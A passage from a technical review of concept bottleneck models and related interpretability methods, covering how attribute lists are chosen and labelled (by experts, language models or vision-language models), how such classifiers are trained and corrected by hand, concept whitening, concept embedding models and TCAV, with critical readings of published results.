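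Not every human-made list meets this last condition. Their own experiments include AwA2, the successor to Lampert and colleagues' animal dataset. Its 85 attributes include "smelly", "fast" and "active", which describe the animal but are not reliably visible in a photograph.

Expert lists also omit some attributes, usually the fine differences between similar classes. Using the 312 attributes of CUB, Selvaraj and colleagues' classifier misclassified 27 of 30 California gulls, 13 of them as Western gulls. It also misclassified 21 of 30 common terns, mostly as Arctic terns. The average attribute labels of the two species in each pair are nearly identical, so even perfect attribute values would hardly separate them.

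To fix this, they added 32 attributes for each of the four species from a list that a language model had written. Errors on the four species fell from 66 to 36 out of 119 photographs, and accuracy over all 200 species rose from 81.5% to 82.6%. This probably overstates the benefit, because they picked the four species by looking at errors on the test photographs. The added attributes also had no human labels, so the gain may come from having 128 extra numbers about each image, even if those numbers don't measure the attributes they are named after.

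### Lists written by language models

A language model can write a list for any set of class names in minutes. LaBo and Label-free CBM, both from 2023, ask GPT-3 which features help to identify each class and then filter the answers. They get the attribute values from CLIP's vectors for images and texts. The value of attribute j in image x is a variant of the cosine similarity

cⱼ = cos(E_image(x), E_text(tⱼ)),

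where tⱼ is the attribute's description in words. LaBo passes these values straight to a linear second stage, while Label-free CBM first trains another network to reproduce them.

The language model lists attributes for one class at a time, so it can repeat the same attribute many times in different words. LaBo's list for CUB has up to 10,000 entries for 200 species. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) name redundancy and poor visual grounding as two main faults of generated lists. Their method, PS-CBM, generates attributes from example images as well as class names, and merges attributes that are active on similar sets of images. On eleven datasets, it improved accuracy by 1.0% to 7.4% over earlier CBMs while using far fewer attributes. But merging by activity could also combine attributes that an expert needs to keep separate. For example,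 Farhadi and colleagues' detectors for "wheel" and "metallic" were active on much the same photographs, but a mechanic would want both.

Very long lists do not seem to be necessary for accuracy. In Selvaraj and colleagues' comparison on CUB, LaBo reached 81.9% with 10,000 attributes, two methods with 400 generated attributes reached 81.4% and 83.4%, and their own classifier reached 83.9% with the expert list and some human labels. A long list may even give high accuracy when its attributes are poor. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave several of these methods the expert list of 112 attributes instead of their own lists and got lower class accuracy than the original papers had reported. They suspect that a long list preserves more information about the class even when its attributes correspond to nothing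 meaningful. If so, high accuracy with a generated list would not be evidence that the list is good.

Generated lists have done worse in medicine, although the evidence is thin. In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues tested Label-free CBM on two medical datasets. It correctly classified only 41.9% of white blood cells, which were divided into five classes, and 55.4% of skin lesions. Their own method, which used expert attributes labelled on a tenth of the images, reached 99.7% and 70.1%. They attribute Label-free CBM's low accuracy to the small number of classes, which gives the language model few names to work from. That can't be the whole explanation, because LaBo reached 92.3% on the same blood cells.

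### Searching for attributes with the data

LaBo and Label-free CBM fix their candidate attributes before looking at which ones predict the class in the data. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, let a language model revise a short list repeatedly instead. Before the search starts, the language model describes every example in short phrases, and the procedure uses these to draw up a first list of K attributes. It then repeats the following steps:

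1. It removes one attribute and sets aside a random part of the examples, such as half.
2. On the other half, it finds the phrases that best predict the class in addition to the remaining attributes.
3. It shows these phrases to the language model, which proposes replacements in the form of questions ("Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?") and answers them for each example.
4. It uses the examples set aside to decide whether to accept a replacement.

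With a single candidate, the probability of acceptance is

α = min{1, p(y_aside | y_shown, new list) / p(y_aside | y_shown, old list)}.

The procedure accepts the new list if it makes the classes of the held-out examples three times as probable as the current one does. If it makes them a third as probable, the procedure accepts it with probability one third, which keeps the search from getting stuck on the first decent list.

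The split is important because the language model needs some of the data to avoid proposing many irrelevant attributes, and the rest must be withheld as independent data for catching its mistakes. Feng and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the search settles on the best-predicting lists of attributes as the number of examples grows, even if the language model's prior is poor. The search returns a collection of lists, and the share that contains a given attribute indicates how certain its selection is.

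They tested the method on CUB by separating the species within each of 37 bird families, without telling the language model that the classes were bird species. The lists had 4 to 10 attributes. Average accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 65.8% for a classifier based on CUB's human attributes and labels and 55.5% for one based on 370 attributes from Label-free CBM. The 95% interval for the new method is 61.4% to 74.7%, so its lead over the human attributes could be due to chance. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the attributes from that of the labels, since the language model both chose and labelled its attributes, while crowdworkers labelled the human list.

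The medical test is more interesting because it had no established list of attributes to start from. A hospital had a model that used laboratory values and similar records to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted. Feng and colleagues added four attributes from the doctors' notes. The area under the ROC curve (the probability that the model ranks a readmitted patient above one who was not) rose from 0.60 to 0.64, which is still weak. Four clinicians then rated the attributes' relevance from 1 to 3. Attributes from the search averaged 2.5, compared with 2.1 or less for those from the other methods. The hospital could act on some of the attributes from the search, for example by making sure that follow-up appointments were scheduled.

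The search doesn't remove duplicates. Its lists for the hospital contained both "substance dependence" and "history of drug use", and in a simulation with known attributes it kept several versions of the smoking question. Feng and colleagues consider this correct, since the versions can't be distinguished using the data alone. A clinician could tell them apart, and choosing between five wordings takes less time than writing a list from scratch.

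A search like this therefore suits problems such as readmission, where nobody knows which of the many possible attributes matter. An expert list works better when the field has an agreed checklist, when people must defend each attribute to colleagues or patients, or when there are too few examples to correct a language model's guesses. Experts can combine the two by starting with their own list and using a language model to look for attributes that separate the classes that get confused, as with the gulls.

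### One table per class

Once the attributes are chosen, the most reliable way to label them is to have an expert check every attribute on every example. Filling in a table with one row per class takes much less expert time. For the 112 attributes usually used from CUB, the table has 22,400 entries, whereas labelling each photograph separately takes 1.3 million labels. The table for Lampert and colleagues' 50 animals has 4,250 entries.

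A table describes a typical member of the class, which may not match what a particular photograph shows. Suppose a wading bird has red legs and the dataset contains 60 photographs of it, 20 of which have the legs hidden by deep water. The table gives all 60 the label "red legs". A network that relied on visible legs might give the attribute a probability of 0.05 in those 20 photographs, and each would add −log 0.05, or about 3, to the training loss. A network that recognized the species from its bill and predicted 0.95 would add only about 0.05 per photograph. Training therefore favors the network that infers leg color from the species. The same happens if only the males have a red crown, or if the young birds are still brown.

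Koh and colleagues' majority vote on CUB produces a table of this kind. AwA2 is a more extreme example. After Selvaraj and colleagues trained their classifier on its labels, the highest-scoring attributes for a photograph of a chimpanzee included "smelly", "fast" and "jungle". The classifier presumably identified the animal as a chimpanzee and output the attributes that the table lists for chimpanzees. If "smelly" is among them, the evaluation counts it as correct.

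Tables work well for attributes that are visible in nearly every photograph of a class, such as the overall color of a species in which the sexes look alike. An expert filling in a table could mark which attributes these are in little extra time and leave the others to be labelled on individual photographs.

### Labelling a small subset

Another option is for experts to label only a few hundred examples. After proving their impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues found in experiments in 2020 that a small number of labelled images was enough to identify the models that disentangled well, even when the labels were imprecise. Semi-supervised CBMs also use a small number of labelled examples to learn listed attributes.

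Hu and colleagues' version, SSCBM, assumes that every training image has a class label but only some have attribute labels. It gives each image without attribute labels two sets of provisional ones. For the first set, it finds the most similar images that have attribute labels and averages those labels, with weights inversely proportional to distance. If there are two such images, one at distance 0.1 with a striped chest and one at distance 0.3 without, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the provisional label is 0.75. For the second set, SSCBM represents each attribute by a vector, compares it with every region of the image, and marks the attribute as present if the average similarity exceeds a threshold. Training penalizes disagreement between the two sets, as well as errors on the real attribute labels and on the classes.

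The table compares SSCBM, which uses attribute labels for 10% of the images, to a concept embedding model (CEM), which uses them for all the images. A CEM is a CBM that represents each attribute by a vector instead of a single number.

| Dataset | Attribute accuracy, CEM with all labels | Attribute accuracy, SSCBM with 10% | Class accuracy, CEM with all labels | Class accuracy, SSCBM with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
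| CUB | 96.4% | 90.9% | 79.8% | 67.7% |
| AwA2 | 95.9% | 96.5% | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| White blood cells | 95.3% | 94.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Skin lesions | 77.2% | 73.7% | 75.9% | 70.1% |

Hu and colleagues summarize this as an average loss of 2.44 points in attribute accuracy and 3.93 points in class accuracy (their table gives 3.79 for the latter), but the loss in class accuracy on CUB is 12 points. Attribute accuracy on CUB also looks better than it is, because only about 20% of the 112 usual attributes are present in a photograph, so a classifier that always answered "absent" would score about 80%. SSCBM's gain over that baseline is two thirds of the gain CEM achieves with all the labels.

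AwA2 is a poor test of how many labelled images a method needs. All photographs of a species have the same attribute labels, so copying the labels from one photograph per species to the rest would give perfect training labels without any new method. SSCBM does not do this and reached only 85.1% with one labelled photograph per species. The skin lesions and blood cells are a better test, because two images of the same class can have different attributes. Labelling only a tenth of those images lowered attribute accuracy by 3.5 points for the skin lesions and 1.3 points for the blood cells.

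Removing one set of provisional labels at a time shows that those from the comparison with image regions contribute most to accuracy. Without them, attribute accuracy fell from 73.7% to 56.1% on the skin lesions, and to 80.6% on CUB, about the score for always answering "absent". Without the labels from similar images, accuracy fell only to 70.1% on the skin lesions and stayed about the same on CUB.

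### Labels from existing rules and other datasets

Organizations often already have rules that experts wrote for another purpose. A bank may flag a card used for five purchases in ten minutes, and each flag can serve as a label for the attribute "unusual frequency". *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (2021) uses such rules as a source of noisy attribute labels. The labels require no new expert time, but they repeat the rules' mistakes. If a thief makes four purchases in ten minutes, the attribute is labelled "absent". The network may also just relearn the rules if it receives the same data as they do. To check for this, an analyst would need to label a small set of transactions by hand.

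Attribute labels can also come from a different dataset. In *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020) wanted to explain why people find some British landscapes more beautiful than others. Their 200,000-plus photographs had beauty ratings but no attribute labels, so they trained the first stage on SUN Attributes, a separate collection of scenes labelled with 102 attributes, and the second stage on the ratings. This meant that no photograph needed both kinds of label. The predictions were slightly less accurate than an ordinary network's on photographs from the same source, and about as accurate on a set from Flickr. The approach depends on an attribute looking much the same in both collections, which is plausible for landscapes but less so for a disease photographed with different equipment.

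### Labels from a vision-language model alone

A VLM needs only an attribute's name to label examples. Debole and colleagues' 2025 study compared labels from three VLMs with human labels. The VLMs were CLIP, Grounding DINO (which draws boxes around whatever a text describes) and LLaVA-Phi3 (which answers yes-or-no questions). Precision is the share of a VLM's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the human labels that it reproduces. Both are averaged over the labels "present" and "absent".

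| VLM | Shapes3D (synthetic objects): precision / recall | CelebA (faces): precision / recall | CUB (birds): precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The results vary surprisingly widely between datasets. Grounding DINO does very well on birds but badly on colored cubes and balls, although its training data surely included basic shapes and colors. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic pictures differ too much from its training images. A VLM that labels one dataset well may label another badly. All three VLMs are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Debole and colleagues expected that larger ones might label better but did not test them because of the computation required.

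Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP assigns a bird's main color to every part of its body, so a mostly orange bird gets high scores for an orange bill, throat, breast and upper tail. By their measure, CLIP's attribute accuracy on CUB was 24.4%, while a classifier built on its scores identified 75.8% of the birds correctly. The 24.4% is more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute figure. It can't be ordinary agreement over yes-or-no labels, since always answering "absent" would score about 90% on the full list of 312 attributes.

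They then added a trainable correction to CLIP's scores and labelled nine photographs per species, or 30% of the training set. Besides fitting these labels, training makes attribute scores similar for photographs of the same class and different for photographs of different classes. Attribute accuracy rose to 63.5% and class accuracy to 81.5%. On white blood cells, a similar correction with labels on half of the images raised attribute accuracy from 42.6% to 64.2%. The drawback on CUB is that training assumes, as a class table does, that two photographs of one species should have the same attributes, even if one shows a male and the other a female.

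### Random and systematic label errors

Whether more data can compensate for wrong labels depends on the kind of error. Suppose a tired annotator gives the wrong answer with probability ε, regardless of what the photograph shows. If the true probability that an attribute is present is p, the label will be "present" with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With ε = 0.1, a clearly striped chest gets the label "striped" 90% of the time and a clearly plain one 10% of the time. A network that learns these frequencies still gives the striped chest a probability above 50% and the plain one a probability below 50%. Its probabilities are less extreme than they should be, and it needs more examples, but it learns the right attribute.

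The errors in CLIP's color labels and in the class table's labels for hidden legs are different because they depend on the image. Each additional photograph of an orange bird would add another wrong label for an orange bill. A network that fits these labels perfectly will have learned "orange bird", and further training on the same labels will not reveal the problem.

Checking a sample of the labels by hand takes little time and shows how accurate they are. If a birder looks at 50 photographs that a vision-language model (VLM) has labelled "orange bill" and 45 are right, the VLM's precision for this attribute is probably between 79% and 96%. Doing this for all 112 attributes takes 5,600 judgements. Debole and colleagues suggest asking people to label the attributes that the VLM labels poorly, and using the VLM's confidence to make training more robust.

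### Spreading expert labels between similar images

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) introduces VH-CBM. Experts label some images, and the method extends their labels to images with nearby embeddings, the vectors into which the VLM converts images. It does not use attribute labels from the VLM, because similar birds may have nearby embeddings even if the VLM is wrong about the color of their bills. Since VH-CBM needs only embeddings, it also works with DINOv3, a network trained without any text.

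The extension uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from a few known values and also says how uncertain each estimate is. The unknown function here is an attribute's score, and the assumption is that images with similar vectors have similar scores. For two vectors z and z′, the similarity is

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where training sets the scale α and the distance ρ over which a label has influence.

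In the simplest case, there is one labelled photograph with a score of 1, the expected score without data is 0, there is no noise, α = 1 and ρ² = 2. For a photograph at distance 1 from the labelled one, the similarity is exp(−1/4), or 0.78. The estimated score is also 0.78, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.78²), or about 0.63. At distance 4, the similarity is 0.02, so the estimate is close to 0 and the standard deviation is almost 1, as if there were no label. With hundreds of labelled photographs, the estimate combines all of them, and the nearest ones count most.

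Some attributes have several exclusive values, such as the color of an object. VH-CBM then estimates a score for each value, mixes the scores with a learned matrix A, and converts them into probabilities:

p(attribute has value j | z) = E[softmax(Aᵀs(z))ⱼ].

The softmax function makes the probabilities add up to 1, so a high score for red lowers the probability of blue. The symbol E is an average over the uncertain scores s(z), which makes the probabilities less extreme. For a yes-or-no attribute with a score of exactly 2, the probability is 0.88. If the score is 2 with a standard deviation of 3, it drops to about 0.72. A linear second stage then learns to predict the class from the attribute scores, using all training images, since these have class labels.

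In their experiments, Debole and colleagues began with 40 labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds. They at one point describe the total, 340, as the number of attributes labelled, but their percentages fit only if it means 340 images' worth of labels, which is 7% of CUB's 4,800 training photographs. At 112 attributes per image, this makes 38,080 judgements, or about 21 hours of work at two seconds per judgement.

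The next table gives attribute F1, averaged over "present" and "absent". A model that always answered "absent" would score about 0.44 on CUB. The three VLM-only models are LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, which uses labels from Grounding DINO. In the skin dataset, the "attributes" are seven diagnoses and the class is benign or malignant.

| Dataset | Share labelled | CBM, all labels | CBM, same share | VLM-only models | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINOv3 |
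|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.7% | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.48–0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

VH-CBM beats every VLM-only model on every dataset, which is strong evidence that a few hundred labelled images are worth having. The comparison with ordinary CBMs is less fair, because VH-CBM starts from a large pretrained network and the CBM with the same share of labels does not. A fairer comparison is with a linear classifier trained on the same vectors and a similar number of labels. VH-CBM did better than this classifier in six of eight combinations of dataset and network, and about equally well in the other two, CelebA and skin lesions, both with DINOv3. So part of the improvement comes from the vectors and the rest from the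 Gaussian processes.

The results on CUB are the most impressive, but CUB shares AwA2's weakness as a test. If the labels are the voted ones, as is usual with these 112 attributes, the complete class table would label every training photograph to the same standard. That table has only 22,400 entries, fewer than the 38,080 judgements needed for 340 photographs. Part of the high score with DINOv3 may also reflect the model's ability to recognize the species.

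CelebA is closer to the situation that VH-CBM is meant for, because attributes such as hair color or make-up have to be labelled on each face. With CLIP, VH-CBM reaches an attribute F1 of 0.69, well above the 0.60 of a CBM with the same share of labels but below the 0.77 of one with all of them. The shortfall against the fully labelled CBM does not show in the class predictions (the person's gender), where VH-CBM scores 0.98 and the fully labelled CBM 0.96. Label-free CBM scores even higher on gender, at 0.99, but its attribute F1 is only 0.58.

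### Knowing when an attribute is uncertain

An expert correcting attribute values needs to know which ones to doubt, so the predicted probabilities should be well calibrated. This means, for example, that an attribute is present in about 70% of the cases where its predicted probability is 70%. To measure calibration error, Debole and colleagues sort the predictions by probability and keep a running total of the differences between outcomes and predictions, divided by the number of cases. The error is the difference between the highest and lowest values of this total. It was between 0.02 and 0.04 for VH-CBM on all four datasets, and between 0.32 and 0.41 for fully labelled CBMs.

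The CBM's error of 0.38 on Shapes3D is odd, because it gets almost every attribute right. A model that gave every attribute a probability of 50% would have an error of 0.36 there, since 14% of the labels are positive. The CBM's error is similarly close to that of such a model on the other datasets. The CBMs probably rank cases well but give scores that cluster around the middle of the scale, which a simple rescaling could correct. The linear classifiers on CLIP's vectors are again the better comparison. Their errors were 0.02 on Shapes3D, 0.07 on skin lesions, 0.23 on CUB and 0.28 on CelebA, so the Gaussian processes bring a real improvement on the last two.

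Good uncertainty estimates should also help with active learning, in which the model selects the labels to request. In each round, VH-CBM draws 95 random images and requests labels only for the attributes whose predictions are least certain, up to the number of labels that 60 complete images would need. On CelebA, this means 2,340 of a possible 3,705 labels per round. For example, an expert would label whether a person's hair is brown or black but skip an obvious smile.

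Active choice gave a small and inconsistent benefit. With CLIP, it raised the final attribute F1 by one to three points over labelling 60 random images completely. With DINOv3, it lowered F1 by two points on Shapes3D and CelebA and by four on skin lesions, and made no difference on CUB. These are averages of three runs, so some of the differences may be noise. Active choice also spreads the same number of questions over more images, so the expert may spend more time looking at images. Someone also has to wait between rounds. Fitting the Gaussian processes took about 45 minutes on CUB and CelebA, though fitting them in parallel would be faster. Until active choice shows a clearer advantage, a team with a few days of a dermatologist's time loses little by picking the images at random.

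## Training a classifier on labelled attributes

Once attribute labels exist, training has two aims. The predicted attribute values should agree with the labels, and the classes that the second stage computes from those values should be right. A CBM's loss adds up both kinds of error:

L = Σᵢ [L_class(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_attr(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its species and cᵢⱼ is its label for attribute j. Attribute labels may come from an expert, a class table or a VLM. For yes-or-no attributes, L_attr is usually the cross-entropy.

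A larger λ gives attribute accuracy more weight relative to class accuracy. Because λ multiplies a sum over the attributes, its effect also depends on how many there are. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the 112 bird attributes, so the attributes together have 1.12 times the weight of the species. They used λ = 1 for the ten signs of arthritis, so the signs together have ten times the weight of the grade.

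### Independent, sequential and joint training

There are three common ways to fit g and f.

- Independent training fits g to the attribute labels and, separately, fits f to the true attribute values. In use, f receives g's predictions instead.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions.
- Joint training minimizes the whole loss at once, so errors in the class also change g.

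As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training without attributes. As λ grows very large, it approaches sequential training.

An invented example shows how the order of training affects f. Suppose that g gives striped chests an average value of 0.6 and plain ones 0.1. Independent training fits f to the true values of 1 and 0 and gives stripes a weight of 2. When f is then applied to g's predictions, stripes raise the score by only 2 × 0.5 = 1. Sequential training can raise the weight to 4, which restores the difference of 2 found with the true values. But if a birder later corrects a 0.1 to 1, the score rises by 3.6, almost twice the difference between a typical striped bird and a typical plain one.

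The table gives Koh and colleagues' results from 2020. For the knees, the errors are root-mean-square errors, and the grade runs from 0 to 3. The last row is for a network trained without attribute labels. Its attribute errors come from linear classifiers trained afterwards on its activations.

| Training | Knees: grade error | Knees: attribute error | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong attributes |
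|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No attribute labels | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Predicting the attributes first did not reduce accuracy on the knee data. On the bird data it reduced accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points, and joint training avoided most of that loss. The networks (ResNet-18 and Inception-v3) are old, so the absolute figures are only of historical interest.

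The last row is the best argument for using attribute labels during training instead of looking for the attributes afterwards. Koh and colleagues also made this comparison with SENN on the knee data and found that linear classifiers recovered the signs of arthritis from it no better than from an ordinary network.

Joint training has the lowest attribute error of all on the birds, but this doesn't show that it has no drawback. The error is measured against the voted labels, so getting better at recognizing the species also lowers it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes a sharper test, using CBMs with only one attribute each. The jointly trained CBMs predicted the target much better than a predictor that received the attribute's true value, so their attribute values must have carried other information (leakage). CBMs trained independently or sequentially had about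 the same error as that predictor.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) treats sequential training as a compromise, because the classifier f adapts to the mistakes of the attribute predictor g, but errors in predicting the class cannot distort the attributes. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) credits joint training with higher class accuracy and sequential training with more robust attributes. It also includes a hybrid that trains g alone for a while and then trains both parts together. Most of the newer CBMs built on CLIP use sequential training, according to the table of methods in Knab and colleagues' survey.

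Attribute labels can also reduce the number of examples that training needs. On the knees, a sequential CBM with about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network with all of it. The birds showed no such saving. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case, in which the attributes are noisy linear functions of the input and the target is a noisy linear function of the attributes. With many training examples, the excess error of independent training, divided by that of direct training, is at most

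((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of attributes, d the number of input dimensions, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the noise variances of the attributes and the target. With 10 attributes, 1,000 dimensions and a tenth as much noise in the attributes as in the target, the bound is 0.1. With ten times as much noise in the attributes, it is 0.91, and the attributes may hardly help. A short list of carefully judged clinical signs is close to the favorable case.

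### Correcting one attribute by hand

Suppose that a linear second stage computes a score for "Savannah sparrow" as

s = 2(striped chest) − 1.5(warm-colored chest) − 0.2,

with invented weights, and converts it into the probability 1/(1 + e^−s). For one photograph, g gives 0.1 for "striped chest" and 0.2 for "warm-colored chest". The score is 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.3 and the probability is 0.43, so the classifier rejects the species.

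A birder sees stripes in the photograph that g missed because the chest is in shadow. She changes 0.1 to 1 and leaves the other value alone. The score becomes 2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.5 and the probability 0.82. Her correction applies only to this photograph and doesn't change the weights, so g will make the same mistake on the next shaded chest.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in the true labels. On the knees, correcting two of the ten signs lowered the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the best results, as expected, since its f had learned from true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when corrected, because its attribute values no longer matched the clinical signs well. A linear f is easier to read, but corrections helped it less than they helped a small nonlinear f that was about as accurate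 beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

The bird experiments also showed large gains, but only after corrections to several groups of attributes, such as the group of all wing colors. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because the experiments assume that experts make no mistakes and that birds of one species always share attributes. The corrections replaced predictions with the voted labels, so each correction gave the model information about the species that a birder looking at the photograph might not have had.

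Correcting an attribute is also technically difficult in the joint and sequential bird models, because f takes logits as input, the unbounded numbers that the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−z) turns into probabilities. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1, so Koh and colleagues set the attribute's logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". The chosen value can greatly affect the score. Logits of 3 and 7 correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.999, which a birder would treat alike, but with a weight of 2 they add 6 and 14 to the score. When f took probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the species error rate before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

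Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) see a deeper problem in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The loss requires each value to predict its attribute but does not prevent it from encoding other information. If it does, knowing that the chest is striped is not enough to determine which number to enter for that value.

### Concept whitening

A CBM's second stage takes only the attribute values as input. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced concept whitening, which keeps all of a layer's activations and rotates them so that some axes align with attributes. It replaces batch normalization, a standard step that centers and rescales each activation.

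The whitening part subtracts the mean μ from the activations z and multiplies by a matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Afterwards each activation has variance 1 and no two are correlated. This does not determine the axes, since any rotation of whitened activations is still white. The same freedom made it impossible to tell two bell-shaped attributes from their sum and difference without labels. Concept whitening uses examples of each attribute to choose the rotation. It looks for perpendicular axes q₁, …, qₖ that maximize

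Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀW(z − μ) over the examples of attribute j).

Training updates the network on the class labels and, every 20 batches, adjusts the rotation using the attribute examples.

The attribute examples can come from a separate dataset. Chen and colleagues classified scenes from Places365 and used objects cropped from COCO images, such as beds and airplanes, as examples of the attributes, so no image needed both a scene label and an attribute label. They replaced one normalization layer in each of four pretrained networks and trained for one more pass over the data, with three attributes at a time. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. A small loss of accuracy is plausible because a rotation discards no information and the next layer can undo it.

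Whitening made the attributes easier to separate. Chen and colleagues calculated the ratio of the similarity between activations for examples of different attributes to the similarity between activations for examples of the same attribute. The ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network, so the activations for a bed resembled those for an airplane almost as much as those for another bed. With whitening, the ratio was 0.35.

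The concepts an axis can represent depend on its layer. In the sixteenth layer of an 18-layer network, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis showed airplanes, while in the second layer they showed white or gray objects on blue backgrounds. Both axes were trained on the same examples, but an early layer can't detect anything as complex as an airplane.

Perpendicular axes are a poor fit for attributes that often occur together. Suppose that, after whitening, the average striped chest and the average warm-colored chest are equally far from the center, in directions 60 degrees apart. The best pair of perpendicular axes misses each direction by 15 degrees, and the average warm-colored chest still gets a "striped chest" value of about a quarter of its distance from the center. An expert who knows that the two attributes occur together cannot give the method this information.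 The method also uses only positive examples, so a label of "absent" has no effect on the rotation. And because the later layers read every axis, including the unnamed ones, changing one value by hand is a less clean correction than in a CBM.

### Concept embedding models

When the list of attributes is too short for the task, a single number per attribute can be too narrow a channel. Concept embedding models (CEMs), from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each attribute a vector instead. For attribute j, the network computes two vectors from the image, cⱼ⁺ for "present" and cⱼ⁻ for "absent". From both it estimates the probability pⱼ that the attribute is present, and it passes on the mixture

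ĉⱼ = pⱼcⱼ⁺ + (1 − pⱼ)cⱼ⁻.

A linear second stage takes the concatenated mixtures as input. With vectors of 16 numbers, 112 attributes would give it 1,792 inputs. The loss has the same form as in joint training, with pⱼ in the attribute term.

To correct an attribute, the user sets pⱼ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. For example, if the network gave stripes a probability of 0.1, setting it to 1 replaces 0.1c⁺ + 0.9c⁻ with c⁺. A technique called RandInt prepares the network for these corrections by randomly replacing a quarter of the probabilities with the true labels during training.

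In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' experiments, CEMs matched or exceeded the class accuracy of ordinary networks. Their advantage over CBMs was largest where the attributes did not determine the class. In one task, which had only six attributes for 256 classes of celebrity faces, the CEM was about 5 percentage points more accurate than even a network without attributes. Corrections also improved CEMs more than CBMs, and a few wrong corrections harmed CEMs less.

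Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this last advantage arises because even the wrong vector carries information useful for the class. Two photographs can both have p = 1 for "striped chest" but have different vectors, such as (1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9). If the weights for a species are 2 and −1, the stripes add 1.8 to the score of the first photograph and −0.3 to that of the second. The user doesn't see this difference, because the explanation lists only the probabilities.

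Among birds with white wings, the vectors for "white wings" also clustered by species. A linear classifier given the vectors for the 28 attributes used in training could predict the other 84 with 94.3% accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this as a sign of interpretability. But with CUB's voted labels, vectors that only identify the species would produce the same result. Almudévar and colleagues argue that CEMs may be less interpretable than ordinary CBMs for this reason. A CEM needs the same attribute labels as a CBM, and those labels don't specify what the extra numbers in each vector should mean.

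### Attribute directions and TCAV

All these methods change the network. An analyst who has to examine a finished one can use TCAV, from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It tests whether an attribute influences a class, for example stripes and "zebra", without altering a single weight:

1. Collect images with stripes, and a set of random images. Some of Kim and colleagues' attributes had only 30 images from a search engine.
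2. Pass both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the attribute's direction.
4. For each zebra photograph x, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(x) · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations.
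5. Report the share of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0.

If the gradient for one photograph is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs with a positive S, regardless of its size, so if 90 of 100 have a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.9. In a layer that feeds the class score linearly, the gradient is the same for every image, so a single direction can only give a TCAV score of 0 or 1.

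Any two sets of images produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep an attribute only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that needs less computation. It uses 30 directions per attribute and compares their scores with the scores of directions between two random sets, which usually average close to 0.5. Repetition is necessary because, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains, the direction depends on which random images the analyst draws. *α-TCAV* (2026) separates this variation from the variation among test images, and notes that averaging over several directions is still the standard remedy.

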